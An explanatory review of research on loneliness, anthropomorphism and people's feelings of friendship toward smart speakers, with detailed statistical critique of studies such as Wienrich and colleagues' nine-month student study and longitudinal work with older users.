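In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016), Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci repeated the gadget study with 178 people and again found that lonelier people saw more human qualities in the gadgets, which included an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. In an added experiment, some participants thought and wrote about a person they were close to and trusted, and others about an acquaintance. The first group then gave the gadgets lower ratings for human qualities than the second did. This is better evidence about devices than the original experiments provide, because the researchers changed people's sense of connection and then measured their view of gadgets. It shows that feeling connected can reduce anthropomorphism for a few minutes, but not that years of loneliness increase it.

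Attachment anxiety (a preoccupation with closeness and a sensitivity to rejection) predicted the ratings better than loneliness did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*. Attachment avoidance (a tendency to keep others at a distance) did not predict them. *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge, and two dimensions* (2022) summarises similar findings for consumer products. Part of the apparent effect of loneliness may therefore come from people with attachment anxiety, who are often lonely and look for reassurance in many places. These findings concern clocks and other products, and applying them to voice assistants is a guess.

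The largest replication, by Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), found what the researchers describe as "weak-to-no" support for the original finding. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* reports their survey of 885 American adults about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. It was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before any data were collected, so the researchers could not drop an unwelcome result or change the analysis to get a better one. Their loneliness scale was longer than the original study's but included its three items, as a reviewer notes in Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*. The sample was large enough for even a correlation of 0.07 to be statistically significant.

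Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls this a non-replication and adds that other follow-up studies gave mixed results, particularly when researchers tried to induce loneliness. Xiao and colleagues did not try to induce it, so their result counts against the link with long-standing loneliness but is little evidence about passing loneliness.

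There are reasons not to treat the failure as final. Xiao and colleagues write in *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* that many answers were at the very bottom of the scale. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no mind, there is little variation for loneliness to explain. The measures for gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, which should all reflect one tendency, also barely correlated with each other. The study also reused the original gadgets, which were by then more than 15 years old. Xiao and colleagues point out that critics could have objected just as easily to new gadgets, because the study would no longer have been a replication.

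They also found that people saw fewer human qualities in gadgets they thought they could control, as the second factor of the three-factor theory predicts. An assistant that mishears requests and does odd things may therefore seem more human than one that works perfectly, whether or not its owner is lonely.

*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* (2024) separates loneliness from isolation. Among 217 adults, each standard deviation of loneliness went with a 0.21 standard deviation stronger current tendency to anthropomorphise. But people with more social ties also scored higher on the questionnaire as a whole, mainly because of their memories of childhood, and the theory predicts the reverse. Dang and Liu also found that feeling more connected went with seeing robots as more human, according to PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency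 to attribute human traits to robots*. Their participants did not interact with real robots.

A strong link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism now looks unlikely, although most of these results would fit a weak one. The implications for smart speakers are less clear. An Echo gives far more social cues than a rolling alarm clock, so lonely people might have more to respond to. But a human voice may make almost everyone respond socially, in which case loneliness would matter less.

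### Surveys of voice assistant users

Griffin and Powell conclude from their review of 30 studies that living alone, isolation and older age are associated with relationships with smart speakers. Twelve of the papers discuss living alone, seven discuss isolation and seven discuss age. In one study, people who lived alone or with one other person were more sensitive to the social benefits of the device. In a South Korean study, more than half of the older participants saw the speaker as a companion, and the researchers thought this share was far higher than in other age groups. Griffin and Powell suggest that loneliness may explain all three patterns, since it is more common among people who are old, isolated or living alone.

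That hypothesis is reasonable, but at least one of the patterns has simpler explanations. Someone who lives alone has nobody else at home to say "good morning" to, and nobody to overhear her talking to the speaker. She may also use it more because she never has to share it or talk over anyone. She could treat it as company for these reasons without being lonely.

Ki and colleagues tried to describe how such a relationship forms. They call it a "para-friendship", a friendship with a media figure that cannot be mutual in the usual way. In their model, users who feel that Alexa is close to them, understands them, is enjoyable and absorbs their attention become more willing to confide in it and come to feel a sense of mutual support. These two parts of para-friendship then make them want to keep using Alexa.

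Among the 335 Alexa users studied, the strongest link in the model was from confiding to support (a standardised coefficient of 0.56). Closeness was linked to confiding (0.29), and understanding and enjoyment were linked to support (0.25 and 0.26). Support was linked to wanting to keep using Alexa (0.38), but confiding had almost no direct link to it (0.02). In a second analysis that also accounted for age, income, usefulness and amount of use, every link in the model was positive.

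The wording of the questions makes these results hard to interpret. Every item on confiding and support begins "If my Alexa was a real person". Users then say, for instance, whether they would share their fears and hopes with that person or could count on them in times of need. A user could agree with every item without ever having told Alexa anything personal, perhaps because she would welcome a helpful and discreet human assistant.

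Ki and colleagues split the users at the average score on their loneliness measure, with 192 above it and 143 below. Most of the model held in both groups, but some links looked stronger among the lonelier users. The coefficient from enjoyment to support was 0.72 among the lonelier users and 0.39 among the others, and the one from closeness to confiding was 0.51 compared with 0.32. So finding Alexa fun or feeling close to it may matter more to lonely people when they judge whether it would make a good confidant. The links from enjoyment to confiding and from closeness to support were also stronger in the lonelier group, by 0.14 and 0.17. The links from understanding were practically the same in both groups, and those from absorption were slightly weaker among the lonelier users.

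These results don't show that the lonelier group felt more friendship for Alexa. The link between enjoyment and support could be steeper in that group whether its levels of both were higher, lower or the same. The correlation between loneliness and the friendship scores would be the simplest evidence, but the paper's table of correlations leaves loneliness out. Ki and colleagues conclude that talking to such assistants helps isolated people "resolve their feelings of loneliness", but they asked people about their loneliness only once, so they could not have seen it change.

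### Ten minutes with Alexa or a robot

Horstmann and Boußard had people talk to a device in a laboratory instead of relying on hypothetical questions. They built on earlier research in which state loneliness, how lonely someone feels at the moment, seemed to make people judge machines more kindly. In one earlier experiment, people who had been made to feel lonely rated a robot as warmer, friendlier and more sociable. General loneliness, which lasts, seemed to have the opposite effect. Chronically lonely people attributed fewer human traits to robots, such as being humble or polite, and found a robot designed to relieve loneliness less appealing.

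Horstmann and Boußard suggest that chronic loneliness makes contact with or through technology less satisfying, so that such contact reminds people of what they are missing. This conflicts with the original gadget study, in which chronically lonelier people saw more human qualities in the gadgets. The two studies used different tasks, and someone could see a robot as quite human and still not like it, but the conflict suggests that the effect of chronic loneliness is not very robust.

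Their own study had 101 participants aged 18 to 35, most of them students. Half talked to Alexa and half to Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each device spoke to some participants in a human style ("this makes me happy") and to others in a mechanical one ("your response has been saved and processed"). For about 10 minutes, the device asked about their lives, their wishes for the future, and happy, unpleasant and sad experiences, always answering its own question first to encourage them to open up. Ordinary Alexa could not have held this conversation in those years. An experimenter in the next room watched by webcam and chose the replies from a script, although participants thought they were talking to a program.

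Afterwards participants rated the device's sociability and competence and their overall impression. Neither state loneliness nor general loneliness was significantly linked to any of these ratings, but people with higher general loneliness tended to rate the device as less sociable (coefficient −0.21, p = 0.057). Chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 6% of the time. The study therefore did not reproduce the contrast found in the earlier research, although the result for general loneliness was in the expected direction.

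The null result for state loneliness is weak evidence. Loneliness averaged 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, so very few people in the study felt lonely at the time. The researchers also measured it only after the conversation. Horstmann and Boußard suggest that talking to any of the devices may have cheered everyone up, but they can't check this without an earlier measurement. If they are right, the loneliness score was partly a result of the conversation, so it can't be treated as a cause of how people judged the conversation.

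The result for general loneliness has different problems. Only 87 people answered all the questions, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.3 but not one of 0.1 or 0.2. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to 0. The link was also the strongest of six the researchers tested, and when six are tested, one will often come close to significance by chance. Their conclusion that general loneliness "is linked to" a less positive view is firmer than this evidence supports.

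The device's behavior made a clearer difference. Participants rated the human style as more sociable than the mechanical one (3.58 against 3.11 out of 5), but when asked directly, they did not notice that it was more human. This fits the idea that people respond to social cues without thinking about them.

### Cause, effect and who took part

The gadget studies have one advantage over surveys of owners. Reading about an alarm clock for two minutes cannot have made anyone lonely, so any correlation must come from loneliness or from something that goes with it, such as attachment anxiety. Owners have lived with their speaker for months, so using it could also have affected how lonely they are.

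Suppose a survey of 200 smart speaker owners finds that 30 of the 100 lonely owners call their speaker a companion, compared with 10 of the 100 who are not lonely. One explanation is that the lonely owners were already lonely when they bought it, and loneliness tripled their chances of coming to see it as a companion.

But the same figures could arise if loneliness had no effect on attachment. Suppose 80 owners were lonely at the start and 120 were not, and a fifth of each group (16 and 24 people) grew attached to the device. Over the next year, 14 of the 24 attached owners who had not been lonely stopped seeing friends and became lonely. So did 6 of the 96 unattached owners in that group, for unrelated reasons. The survey would again find that 30 of the 100 lonely owners were attached, compared with 10 of the 100 others.

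A survey can also miss a real effect. Suppose loneliness tripled the chance of attachment, so that 30 of 100 lonely owners and 10 of 100 others became attached to the speaker. If 15 of those 30 then stopped being lonely because the speaker comforted them, 15 of the 85 remaining lonely owners would be attached (18%), compared with 25 of the 115 others (22%). Lonely owners would look slightly less likely to befriend the device, even though they had been three times as likely.

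The choice of participants causes a separate problem, which following people over time does not solve. Griffin and Powell found no study that sampled the general population and looked at who came to see the speaker as a social being. Researchers mostly recruited groups they expected to benefit. In the 12 papers that reported living arrangements, 48% of participants lived alone, a much larger share than among adults in general. If half of the lonely pensioners in a study call Alexa a companion, researchers can't tell whether loneliness is the reason unless they also include pensioners who are not lonely, because half of those might say the same.

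Comparing participants with each other helps only partly. Jones and colleagues, for example, found that lonelier older people greeted Alexa more, but this finding can't show whether older people befriend it more than younger ones do. Recruiting only lonely people also makes the effect of loneliness harder to detect, because their loneliness scores vary less. In the earlier example of a study that admits only people who score 50 or more, the standard deviation of scores falls from 10 to about 4.5. A correlation of 0.30 between loneliness and friendship in the whole population would shrink to about 0.14 among those recruits, and a study would need around 400 of them to detect it reliably.

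## A nine-month study of students given a smart speaker

Wienrich and colleagues gave smart speakers to students who had none and questioned them repeatedly over the following months. The students were not selected for loneliness. Most surveys of smart speaker owners, by contrast, begin after people have bought a device and got used to it. *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior* reports that one group of students came to see the assistant as more of a friend and that this group was lonelier than the rest, though both findings are weaker than they first appear.

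### The students and the schedule

Researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany recruited 106 students who said they did not own a smart speaker. They excluded five who turned out to have a device with a voice assistant, five who took part unreliably and one who left the university. That left 95 students, but the researchers had data from only 85, and the paper does not account for the other ten. The 85 were aged 17 to 23. Seventy were women, seven were men and eight gave their gender as diverse.

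Students received an Amazon Echo Dot or a Google Home Mini, along with a gadget to control, such as a smart plug or a light bulb. For about four months they used the speaker however they liked and filled in 13 online questionnaires. The researchers then taught the students more about what the assistant could do, asked them to play games with it and had them try a relaxation program. They recorded interviews with the students afterwards, and the students gave the devices back after nine months.

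The published analysis covers only the first four months (118 days), because the interventions could have changed how students used the device. The nine months given in the abstract is how long the students had the speakers.

The paper is inconsistent about which winter the results describe. The text dates them from 30 October 2021 to 25 February 2022, but a table puts the measurements a year earlier. Germany spent the winter of 2020–21 in a pandemic lockdown, with bars and restaurants closed and strict limits on meeting people. If the table is right, the students got their speakers at an unusually lonely time, and the results may not apply to ordinary student life.

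Wienrich and colleagues argue persuasively that social roles take time to form and that they form at home, so a short laboratory session will miss them. Earlier long-term studies had mostly described which functions people used. In *Adopting Just Another Digital Assistant or Establishing Social Interactions*, Carolus and Wienrich (2022) set out a plan to combine questionnaires, the providers' logs and interviews, to compare what users report with what they do. That paper appeared after the students had returned their devices, so it cannot serve as a preregistration, which would have committed the team to an analysis in advance. The 2023 paper is openly exploratory and has research questions instead of hypotheses.

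### Almost nobody called it a friend

In February, after 15 weeks with the device, 73 students rated how well five roles described their assistant, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "Information source" averaged 6.06, "entertainment provider" 5.54 and "administrative assistant" 3.81. "Companion" averaged 1.63 and "friend" 1.20.

The averages and standard deviations limit how many students can have agreed. For "friend", the standard deviation was 0.60, so at most one of the 73 students can have chosen a rating above the midpoint of 4. At least 60 must have chosen the lowest rating available. For "companion", the standard deviation was 1.04, so at most five can have chosen a rating above the midpoint.

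Wienrich and colleagues list the low Cronbach's alpha of the five ratings as a limitation and say that measurement error could have affected the result. But a low alpha is unsurprising when the ratings cover such different roles. Nearly everyone also gave the same answer for "friend", and an item with so little variation can hardly correlate with anything. Neither explanation is a reason to doubt that the students meant their answer.

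### Dividing the students into two groups

The researchers put more weight on the adapted friendship questionnaire. In February the students averaged 2.26 on its scale from 1 to 6. The team then used k-means clustering to divide them into two groups based on their scores on six subscales of the February questionnaire. This procedure starts with a provisional centre for each group, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. It produced a "friend cluster" of 40 students and a "non-friend cluster" of 33.

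K-means divides data into however many groups the researcher chooses, even if the data contain no natural groups. With k set to two, it would split the heights of a thousand adults into a tall group and a short group, although most people are somewhere in the middle. To choose the number, the researchers compared 23 statistical indices. Two groups scored best on ten of them, three groups on six, and eight or more on seven. The researchers call this a majority for two, but ten is less than half of 23. Two groups may be a convenient way to describe the students, but this result is poor evidence that there are two kinds of user.

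The label "friend" is also too strong. Besides having a low overall average, the group scored above the midpoint of 3.5 on only one of the six subscales, trust and loyalty (3.62). It averaged 3.31 on attachment, 2.84 on frankness and 2.08 on exclusiveness.

| Measure | "Friend" group | "Non-friend" group | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship quality in February (1 to 6) | 2.82 | 1.53 | used to form the groups |
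| Overlapping circles (1 = most separate) | 1.58 | 1.09 | 0.003 |
| Empathy with the assistant | 3.31 | 1.69 | < 0.001 |
| Would recommend it to others (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.39 | < 0.001 |
| Will go on using a voice assistant (1 to 5) | 3.03 | 2.70 | 0.340 |
| Commands per day | 5.55 | 3.73 | 0.425 |
| Social loneliness (1 to 7) | 3.03 | 2.30 | 0.013 |
| Emotional loneliness (1 to 7) | 3.88 | 3.40 | 0.032 |

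The empathy difference is the largest in the paper (d = 1.78). Its size is less surprising because the empathy items include feeling connected to the assistant, which overlaps with the friendship questionnaire. The circles suggest little closeness in either group. The "non-friend" group averaged 1.09, so at least 30 of its 33 students must have chosen the most separate pair, and the "friend" group's average was only about half a step closer.

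The "friend" group also gave higher ratings to almost everything else. They found the assistant more enjoyable, practical, stimulating and inspiring, but also eerier (3.55 against 2.91 out of 5). Wienrich and colleagues suggest that the eeriness reflects the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about something that is almost but not quite human. A simpler possibility is that some students were more engaged with the study or tended to choose higher numbers. When asked whether they would keep using a voice assistant after the study, the "friend" group were lukewarm and did not differ significantly from the others, which casts some doubt on whether they saw it as a friend in the usual sense.

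### Did the groups grow apart?

The students had first filled in the friendship questionnaire on 26 November, 11 weeks before the February one. Among those who answered both times, the "friend" group's average rose from 2.30 to 2.82, while the other group's went from 1.65 to 1.53, which was not a statistically significant change. Wienrich and colleagues conclude that the "friend" group increasingly saw the assistant as having the qualities of a friend and the other group did not.

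The researchers formed the groups from the February scores and then looked back at November, which is a problem because regression to the mean works backwards in time as well as forwards. If a student had a good laugh with Alexa the night before the February questionnaire, she might have scored half a point higher than usual. That half point helps to put her in the "friend" group, but it is missing from her November score, so she seems to have grown fonder of the device. A student who was annoyed with it that week goes into the other group and seems to have grown less fond of it. With enough such students, the groups will appear to diverge even if nobody's underlying opinion has changed.

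The published averages are enough for a rough estimate of how much this matters. The gap between the groups was 2.82 − 1.53 = 1.29 in February and 2.30 − 1.65 = 0.65 in November. When people are grouped by their later scores, the expected gap at the earlier date is:

earlier gap = later gap × correlation between the two scores × (earlier standard deviation ÷ later standard deviation)

If scores were equally spread out on both dates, the last term is 1, and a correlation of 0.65 ÷ 1.29, or about 0.5, between November and February scores would produce the November gap. With that correlation, grouping by the February scores would make the gap appear to double without any real divergence.

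The scores were probably more spread out in February than in November, though. The standard errors in the paper imply standard deviations of about 0.64 in November and 0.79 in February, which raises the required correlation to about 0.6. The paper does not give the actual correlation, but it can be estimated at about 0.57 from the test of whether the groups changed differently, because that test depends on how much individual students' scores moved. So the November gap is close to what the method of grouping would produce with these spreads.

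The same figures can be used to estimate what the researchers would have found if they had grouped the students differently:

| Students grouped by | Gap in November | Gap in February |
|---|---|---|
| February scores (published) | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| November scores (calculated) | about 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Average of both scores (calculated) | about 0.9 | about 1.2 |

Grouping the students by their November scores would have made them seem to converge. Grouping them by the average of both scores, which favours neither date, still shows the gap widening, but by about 0.3 points instead of 0.64. So some of the divergence is probably real, perhaps a little under half. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded and the clustering used six subscales instead of the total score.

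The average for all students rose from about 2.0 to 2.2, a change that the choice of groups cannot explain. This small increase is the best evidence in the study that friendship grew. But on a scale from 1 to 6, students still disagreed on average, only slightly less clearly than before. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether students would have warmed as much to another new household device.

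The results for empathy have a similar problem. The gap between the groups grew from 1.03 in early December to 1.64 in mid-February. But the scores that defined the groups were collected ten weeks after the December measurement and only a week before the February one. Answers given a week apart usually agree better than answers given ten weeks apart, so the February gap would tend to be larger anyway. Across all students, empathy barely changed (2.42 to 2.49).

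Other measures give little sign of a growing bond. The circles showed no change over time in either group, and students did not come to see the assistant as significantly more human. Their sense of another person in the room fell from 2.65 to 2.43 across both groups. They also found the device less stimulating over the winter, mainly because the "non-friend" group lost interest. Emotional reactions to the assistant became stronger, but that measure includes antipathy as well as fondness.

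### What the logs add

The logs are the most valuable part of the study because they record what students said to the speaker, which isn't affected by a student's tendency to give high ratings on every questionnaire. Complete logs existed for 48 students, 27 in the "friend" group and 21 in the other.

The "friend" group averaged 5.55 commands a day and the others 3.73, but individuals varied so much that a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.425). Over the whole period, the averages were 481 and 398 commands (p = 0.708). The data therefore do not show that the "friend" group used the devices more frequently, although the abstract describes it that way.

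The "friend" group used the assistant more for what the paper calls support, with 87 requests per person against 21. This category covers alarms, timers, reminders, shopping lists and similar functions, not emotional support. Requests for alarms and the time (54 against 4) accounted for about three quarters of the difference. Someone who wakes up to Alexa every morning may well feel more warmly towards it than someone who only plays music on it, but the warmth might also come from its usefulness.

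The category closest to friendship is social interaction, which covers greetings, politeness, questions about the assistant's personality, remarks addressed to "you", and insults. Over 118 days, the "friend" group averaged 52 social interactions per person, or less than one every two days, while the others averaged 17, or one a week (p = 0.028). The difference was clearest for greetings and goodbyes, which averaged 9.2 per person in the "friend" group and 0.5 in the other (p = 0.014). The standard deviation for greetings and goodbyes in the "friend" group was 17, nearly twice the average, so a few students who greeted the speaker regularly probably account for much of the difference.

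Some of the other claims rest on very few remarks. Wienrich and colleagues write that the "friend" group was more likely to apologise to the assistant. That group averaged 0.11 apologies per person, which is three apologies from 27 students in four months. The other group made none, and the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.083).

The researchers also looked at whether students' commands grew longer over time. The "friend" group averaged 3.88 words per command in the first four weeks and 3.92 in the last four, while the others went from 3.34 to 2.87. The "friend" group therefore hardly changed between the two periods, although the paper describes a positive trend. The others used fewer words, as people often do once they have learned which words a device needs. The researchers add that the length of a command may also depend on the function, since "stop" is shorter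 than a request for the news.

Six of the 43 functions tested differ at p < 0.05, while chance alone would produce about two. The Bonferroni correction, the usual strict adjustment for that many tests, would require p to be below about 0.001, and none of the six comes close. But all six differ in the same direction, and three of them (greetings, questions about the assistant's personality and direct address) are what one would expect from people who treat the device socially. The logs therefore modestly support the idea that the friendship questionnaire measures something real about behaviour, though no single function would be convincing by itself.

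### Loneliness in the two groups

The "friend" group was lonelier, which is the important result for the claim that lonely people befriend the device. The difference in social loneliness was 0.73 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (d = 0.60), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29 between loneliness and being in the "friend" group. With only 72 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.49. Both groups scored below the midpoint of 4 on both kinds of loneliness, so the study compared students who were mostly not lonely with students who were even less lonely.

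The result for emotional loneliness is doubtful. The paper gives it a p-value of 0.032 and the same test statistic as social loneliness (t = 2.56), although the averages are different. Recalculating the test from the published averages and standard deviations gives t = 1.88 and p = 0.065, just short of significance. The averages or the test may be misprinted, but the paper does not show which.

A habit of agreeing with statements cannot fully explain why the "friend" group scored higher on both emotional and social loneliness. It might have inflated their emotional loneliness scores, because those items are worded negatively and agreeing with them means being lonelier. But agreeing with the social loneliness items means being less lonely, so the same habit would have lowered those scores.

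Chance is harder to rule out because loneliness was one of 11 comparisons of personality and attachment. A Bonferroni correction would require p to be below 0.0045, and none of the 11 results meets that standard. However, four of them had published p-values below 0.05, where chance would usually produce one or none. Because the measures overlap, the four results are not independent evidence, but the overlap also makes the correction stricter than it needs to be. The link between loneliness and friendship is plausible and deserves another test with more people.

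The other two significant differences were in fear of closeness and lack of trust. Wienrich and colleagues describe the "friend" group as attachment-anxious, but these two scales are nearer to attachment avoidance. Fear of separation, which is nearer to anxiety, did not differ significantly. By contrast, Bartz and colleagues had found that anxiety, but not avoidance, predicted anthropomorphism of gadgets such as the rolling alarm clock. Perhaps a voice assistant appeals to people who find closeness difficult because they can talk to it without facing demands or judgement. Wienrich and colleagues suggest something like this when they call it a low-threat alternative to human contact. With such a small sample, though, the disagreement between the studies may be noise.

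Students answered the loneliness questionnaire once, at some point during the four months, and the paper does not say when. The study therefore cannot show whether having the speaker made anyone more or less lonely. It also cannot show that the loneliness came before the friendship, since students may have had the device for weeks when they answered. The paper says at one point that personality "determined the emergence and manifestation of role attribution", a claim that a single measurement cannot support. Elsewhere it says, more accurately, that the results show only correlations.

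### The researchers' own cautions

Wienrich and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were young, mostly female and comfortable with technology, and that they studied only two assistants. They could not check how conscientiously students made the speaker part of their daily lives. They also lost data, and some of the log files were empty. They argue, fairly, that the study shows how people use these devices in their own homes, which a laboratory study cannot. But of the 106 students recruited, only 73 were included in the clustering, 68 in the analysis of change in friendship and 48 in the log analysis, and the comparison of command lengths seems to have used 33. Students who had lost interest in the device may well have been among those who dropped out.

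The researchers describe the differences between the groups' scores as "not being particularly large", but do not discuss the number of tests or the effect of grouping students by their later scores. The paper contains more than 100 comparisons between the groups, with no correction across the different measures. This matters most for the logs and for loneliness, where even the differences the researchers single out have p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. Many of the differences in empathy and enjoyment are far too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear how much new information they add, since people who answer one set of questions about a device warmly will usually answer the next set warmly too.

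The paper shows other signs of careless reporting besides the dates and the repeated test statistic. It gives the answer range for neuroticism as 0 to 4, but the "friend" group's average is 4.28. It gives the range for the feeling of security as 1 to 5, but reports an average of 4.85 with a standard deviation of 1.12, which is impossible on that scale. The researchers probably used wider answer ranges than the paper states. These errors do not overturn the main results, but they make it unwise to rely on any one number.

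### Later papers from the project

The study was part of MOTIV, a project funded by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt). According to bidt's *MOTIV*, the project aimed to investigate how people understand and misunderstand voice assistants. In bidt's interview *There is still a lot of future music*, Wienrich said that users "often develop an emotional relationship with their voice assistants" and even tell them secrets. She was describing research in general, and the students' direct ratings in her own study give little evidence that users often form such relationships.

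After the long-term study, the team turned to training. In *Empower the user*, Markus, Pfister and colleagues (2024) examined how teaching people how assistants work affects the way they use and socially perceive them. In *Master your practice!*, Baumann, Markus and colleagues (2025) examined the same effects for lessons in handling the device. The selected publications on the University of Würzburg's *MOTIV* page include further studies of training in privacy and awareness of algorithms.

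The most relevant of these to friendship are two experiments by Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*. Students took short online lessons, one on why people perceive technology as human and the other on how assistants can persuade users and how users can resist. The training made the assistants seem less human to them. This fits the three-factor theory, which predicts that people anthropomorphise something less when they know more about it. It also suggests that scores on the friendship questionnaire may depend partly on what users believe about the technology, as well as on what they lack in their social lives. The experiments were designed to test effects on persuasion, privacy and control, so they don't show whether such lessons would change anyone's attachment or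 loneliness.

The team's attitude to friendship seems to have shifted between the two papers. In 2023, Wienrich and colleagues proposed using the friendship subscales as guidelines for designing assistants that build deeper relationships, for instance by asking users about their plans. They noted that this could increase customer loyalty but warned about impulsive shopping and the disclosure of private information. In 2025, Markus and colleagues treated the same human qualities mainly as a means of influence that users should learn to recognise. They cite the 2023 study, among others, for the claim that people who see an assistant as a companion or friend interact with it more frequently and more personally. The logs give some support to the claim that these interactions are more personal, but the daily commands don't show that they are more frequent.

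The team does not appear to have published the interviews, the part of the project most likely to explain the scores. The interviewers asked whether students saw the assistant as a social partner, so the answers could show whether a student with a high friendship score felt some affection for it or just found it reliable. The 2023 paper also leaves out the results of the games and the relaxation program, but its data are in an open repository. Other researchers could use them to calculate the correlation between the November and February scores directly and to test, without dividing the students into groups, whether lonelier students gave higher friendship ratings.

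## How users' attachment changes over months and years

In an 11-week study, students' friendship scores for their voice assistant rose slightly, but people can keep a smart speaker for years. The longest study of this kind of attachment lasted two and a half years, and the parents in it reported little friendship with their assistant. Smaller studies of older people found more friendship, although some participants lost their early warmth toward the assistant within three weeks and others grew attached only gradually.

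### Parents over two and a half years

Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues surveyed 128 parents online every six months for *Are Voice Assistants Becoming Family Members?* Each parent had at least one child and one voice assistant at home. Parents rated how often they and their children used the assistant and how connected each felt to it. They also answered questions about how useful it was, how human it seemed and what they felt towards it.

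Parents who enjoyed the assistant, or who would be sad to lose it, used it more often. Seeing it as a friend was not significantly linked to how often they used it, and parents generally rated it low as a friend. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that parents see the assistant as a useful and enjoyable tool and tend to resist the idea that it is a friend.

The low ratings are more informative than the lack of a link with use, because the ratings probably varied too little for a link to show. They are also consistent with the Würzburg students' rejection of the role of friend. The researchers' decision to class sadness with enjoyment, as a feeling about something useful and pleasant, is more debatable. People can be sad to lose a favourite radio, but missing someone is also part of friendship, so a parent who would be sad to lose Alexa may feel a little more for it than the researchers conclude.

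These parents may sometimes have been lonely, but they had other people at home to talk to, so the results can't show what two and a half years with an Echo would mean to a widower who lives alone.

The ratings of children's feelings are second-hand, and children may see the device differently. For *He Is Just Like Me* (2020), Garg and Sengupta interviewed 18 families and analysed their conversation history with Google Home. According to a summary in *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), children were more inclined than adults to see the device as a member of the family, and they thought it could have thoughts and feelings. A parent who thinks of the speaker as a tool may not notice that a child worries about hurting its feelings.

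### Older people's views in the first weeks and months

People's opinions of a new smart speaker can change considerably in three weeks. For *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"* (2019), Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar installed Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83. None had used a voice assistant before, and all used computers, tablets or smartphones less than once a day. Six lived alone. The researchers interviewed them four times, collected the device logs and asked them through a daily automated phone call how they had used the device.

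Two of the seven became less attached. A 65-year-old man first compared Alexa to a person or companion but ended by calling it "a good object to have". An 83-year-old woman first described it as company, but by the last interview she felt she was talking to a program. Two other women became more attached. One felt odd talking to a machine at first but came to think of Alexa as "an invisible friend". The other felt silly at first, but by the third week she was wishing it good morning and thanking it. Because these changes went in opposite directions, the average questionnaire score for these four people might hardly have changed.

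The participants' comments suggest why some became more attached to Alexa and others less. Embarrassment about talking to a machine wears off with practice, so people feel freer to treat it socially, but over the same weeks they also find out what it can't do. Both people who became less attached were disappointed by its chat feature. The man complained that it asked questions instead of listening, and the woman thought it probably gave everybody the same replies.

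The participants may have used the speaker more than they would have without the study, because Pradhan and colleagues had trained them and the daily calls reminded them it was there.

Blocker, Kadylak and Rogers interviewed another seven older people by phone every month for four months. They had little or no experience of smart speakers and used an Echo Show 5, which has a screen. According to Griffin and Powell, the participants consistently called the device "she" and spoke of companionship, and two called Alexa a friend. That is 29%, but with so few people the true rate among similar users could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

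Friendship was less common in a larger study, *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone* (Tang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), which gave Echo Dots to 13 people who lived alone and had an average age of 76. After eight weeks, participants rarely described the device as a friend, though 12 liked its quiet presence in the house. One woman said that she had really got into using it only in the last few weeks and that people her age might need longer. Short studies can therefore miss attachment that develops slowly.

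In *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers*, Chang, Sheng and Gu (2024) interviewed 20 people in Shanghai, aged 61 to 77, who had used a speaker for between six months and three years. One man of 67 had owned his for two and a half years. His son had bought it for him to listen to music, but it gradually became "a 'person' accompanying me", and he found it peaceful to read with the speaker beside him. A woman of 69 thought the speaker's practical uses weren't all that special, but she valued the feeling that someone was sharing each day with her and taking care of her.

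Chang and colleagues conclude that people first warm to the speaker because it is useful, that companionship then strengthens the bond, and that the bond keeps them using it. They cite Kim and Choudhury's (2021) longitudinal study of older users as evidence of such emotional connections. The sequence is plausible, but Chang and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so the evidence for it depends on what people remembered of their first months. They also interviewed only people who were still using a speaker, and acknowledge that they paid little attention to those who had stopped.

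### Novelty and dropout

The novelty effect, the extra interest people take in something because it is new, can make early attachment look stronger than it will later be. In the first fortnight, an owner may ask Alexa for jokes, introduce it to visitors and tell an interviewer that it is wonderful company. Months later, she may use it only for the news. *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time* reports on the first month of a six-month study in which 20 older people received a Google Nest Hub. Novelty is probably strongest in that month.

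Voice assistant use can become routine without falling sharply. In *Understanding the Long-Term Use of Smart Speaker Assistants*, Bentley and colleagues (2018) analysed 65,499 commands to Google Home devices in 88 homes over an average of 110 days, or about seven commands a day per home. Commands for some purposes grew longer as people tried new ways of asking, but people explored few new topics and seem to have kept to a handful of uses.

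*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed an Italian woman with Down syndrome for nine months. She usually made between 600 and 850 requests a month, mostly to play music and control the device. Her busiest month came after an August when the speaker was off, which Senette suggests may reflect renewed interest. If so, a break from the device can restore some of its novelty.

The woman used Alexa steadily and also showed signs of a bond with it. After the first period of use, she began to greet it in the morning, say goodnight and ask how it was, mainly when she was alone with it. She called it "my Alexa" and worried that relatives who used it would change its behaviour or preferences.

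Senette describes this tendency as growing, but the logs don't clearly show that. Social remarks made up roughly 10% to 16% of her requests each month, and the increase over time was not statistically significant (correlation 0.38, p = 0.31). With only nine monthly figures, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so a gradual increase is still possible.

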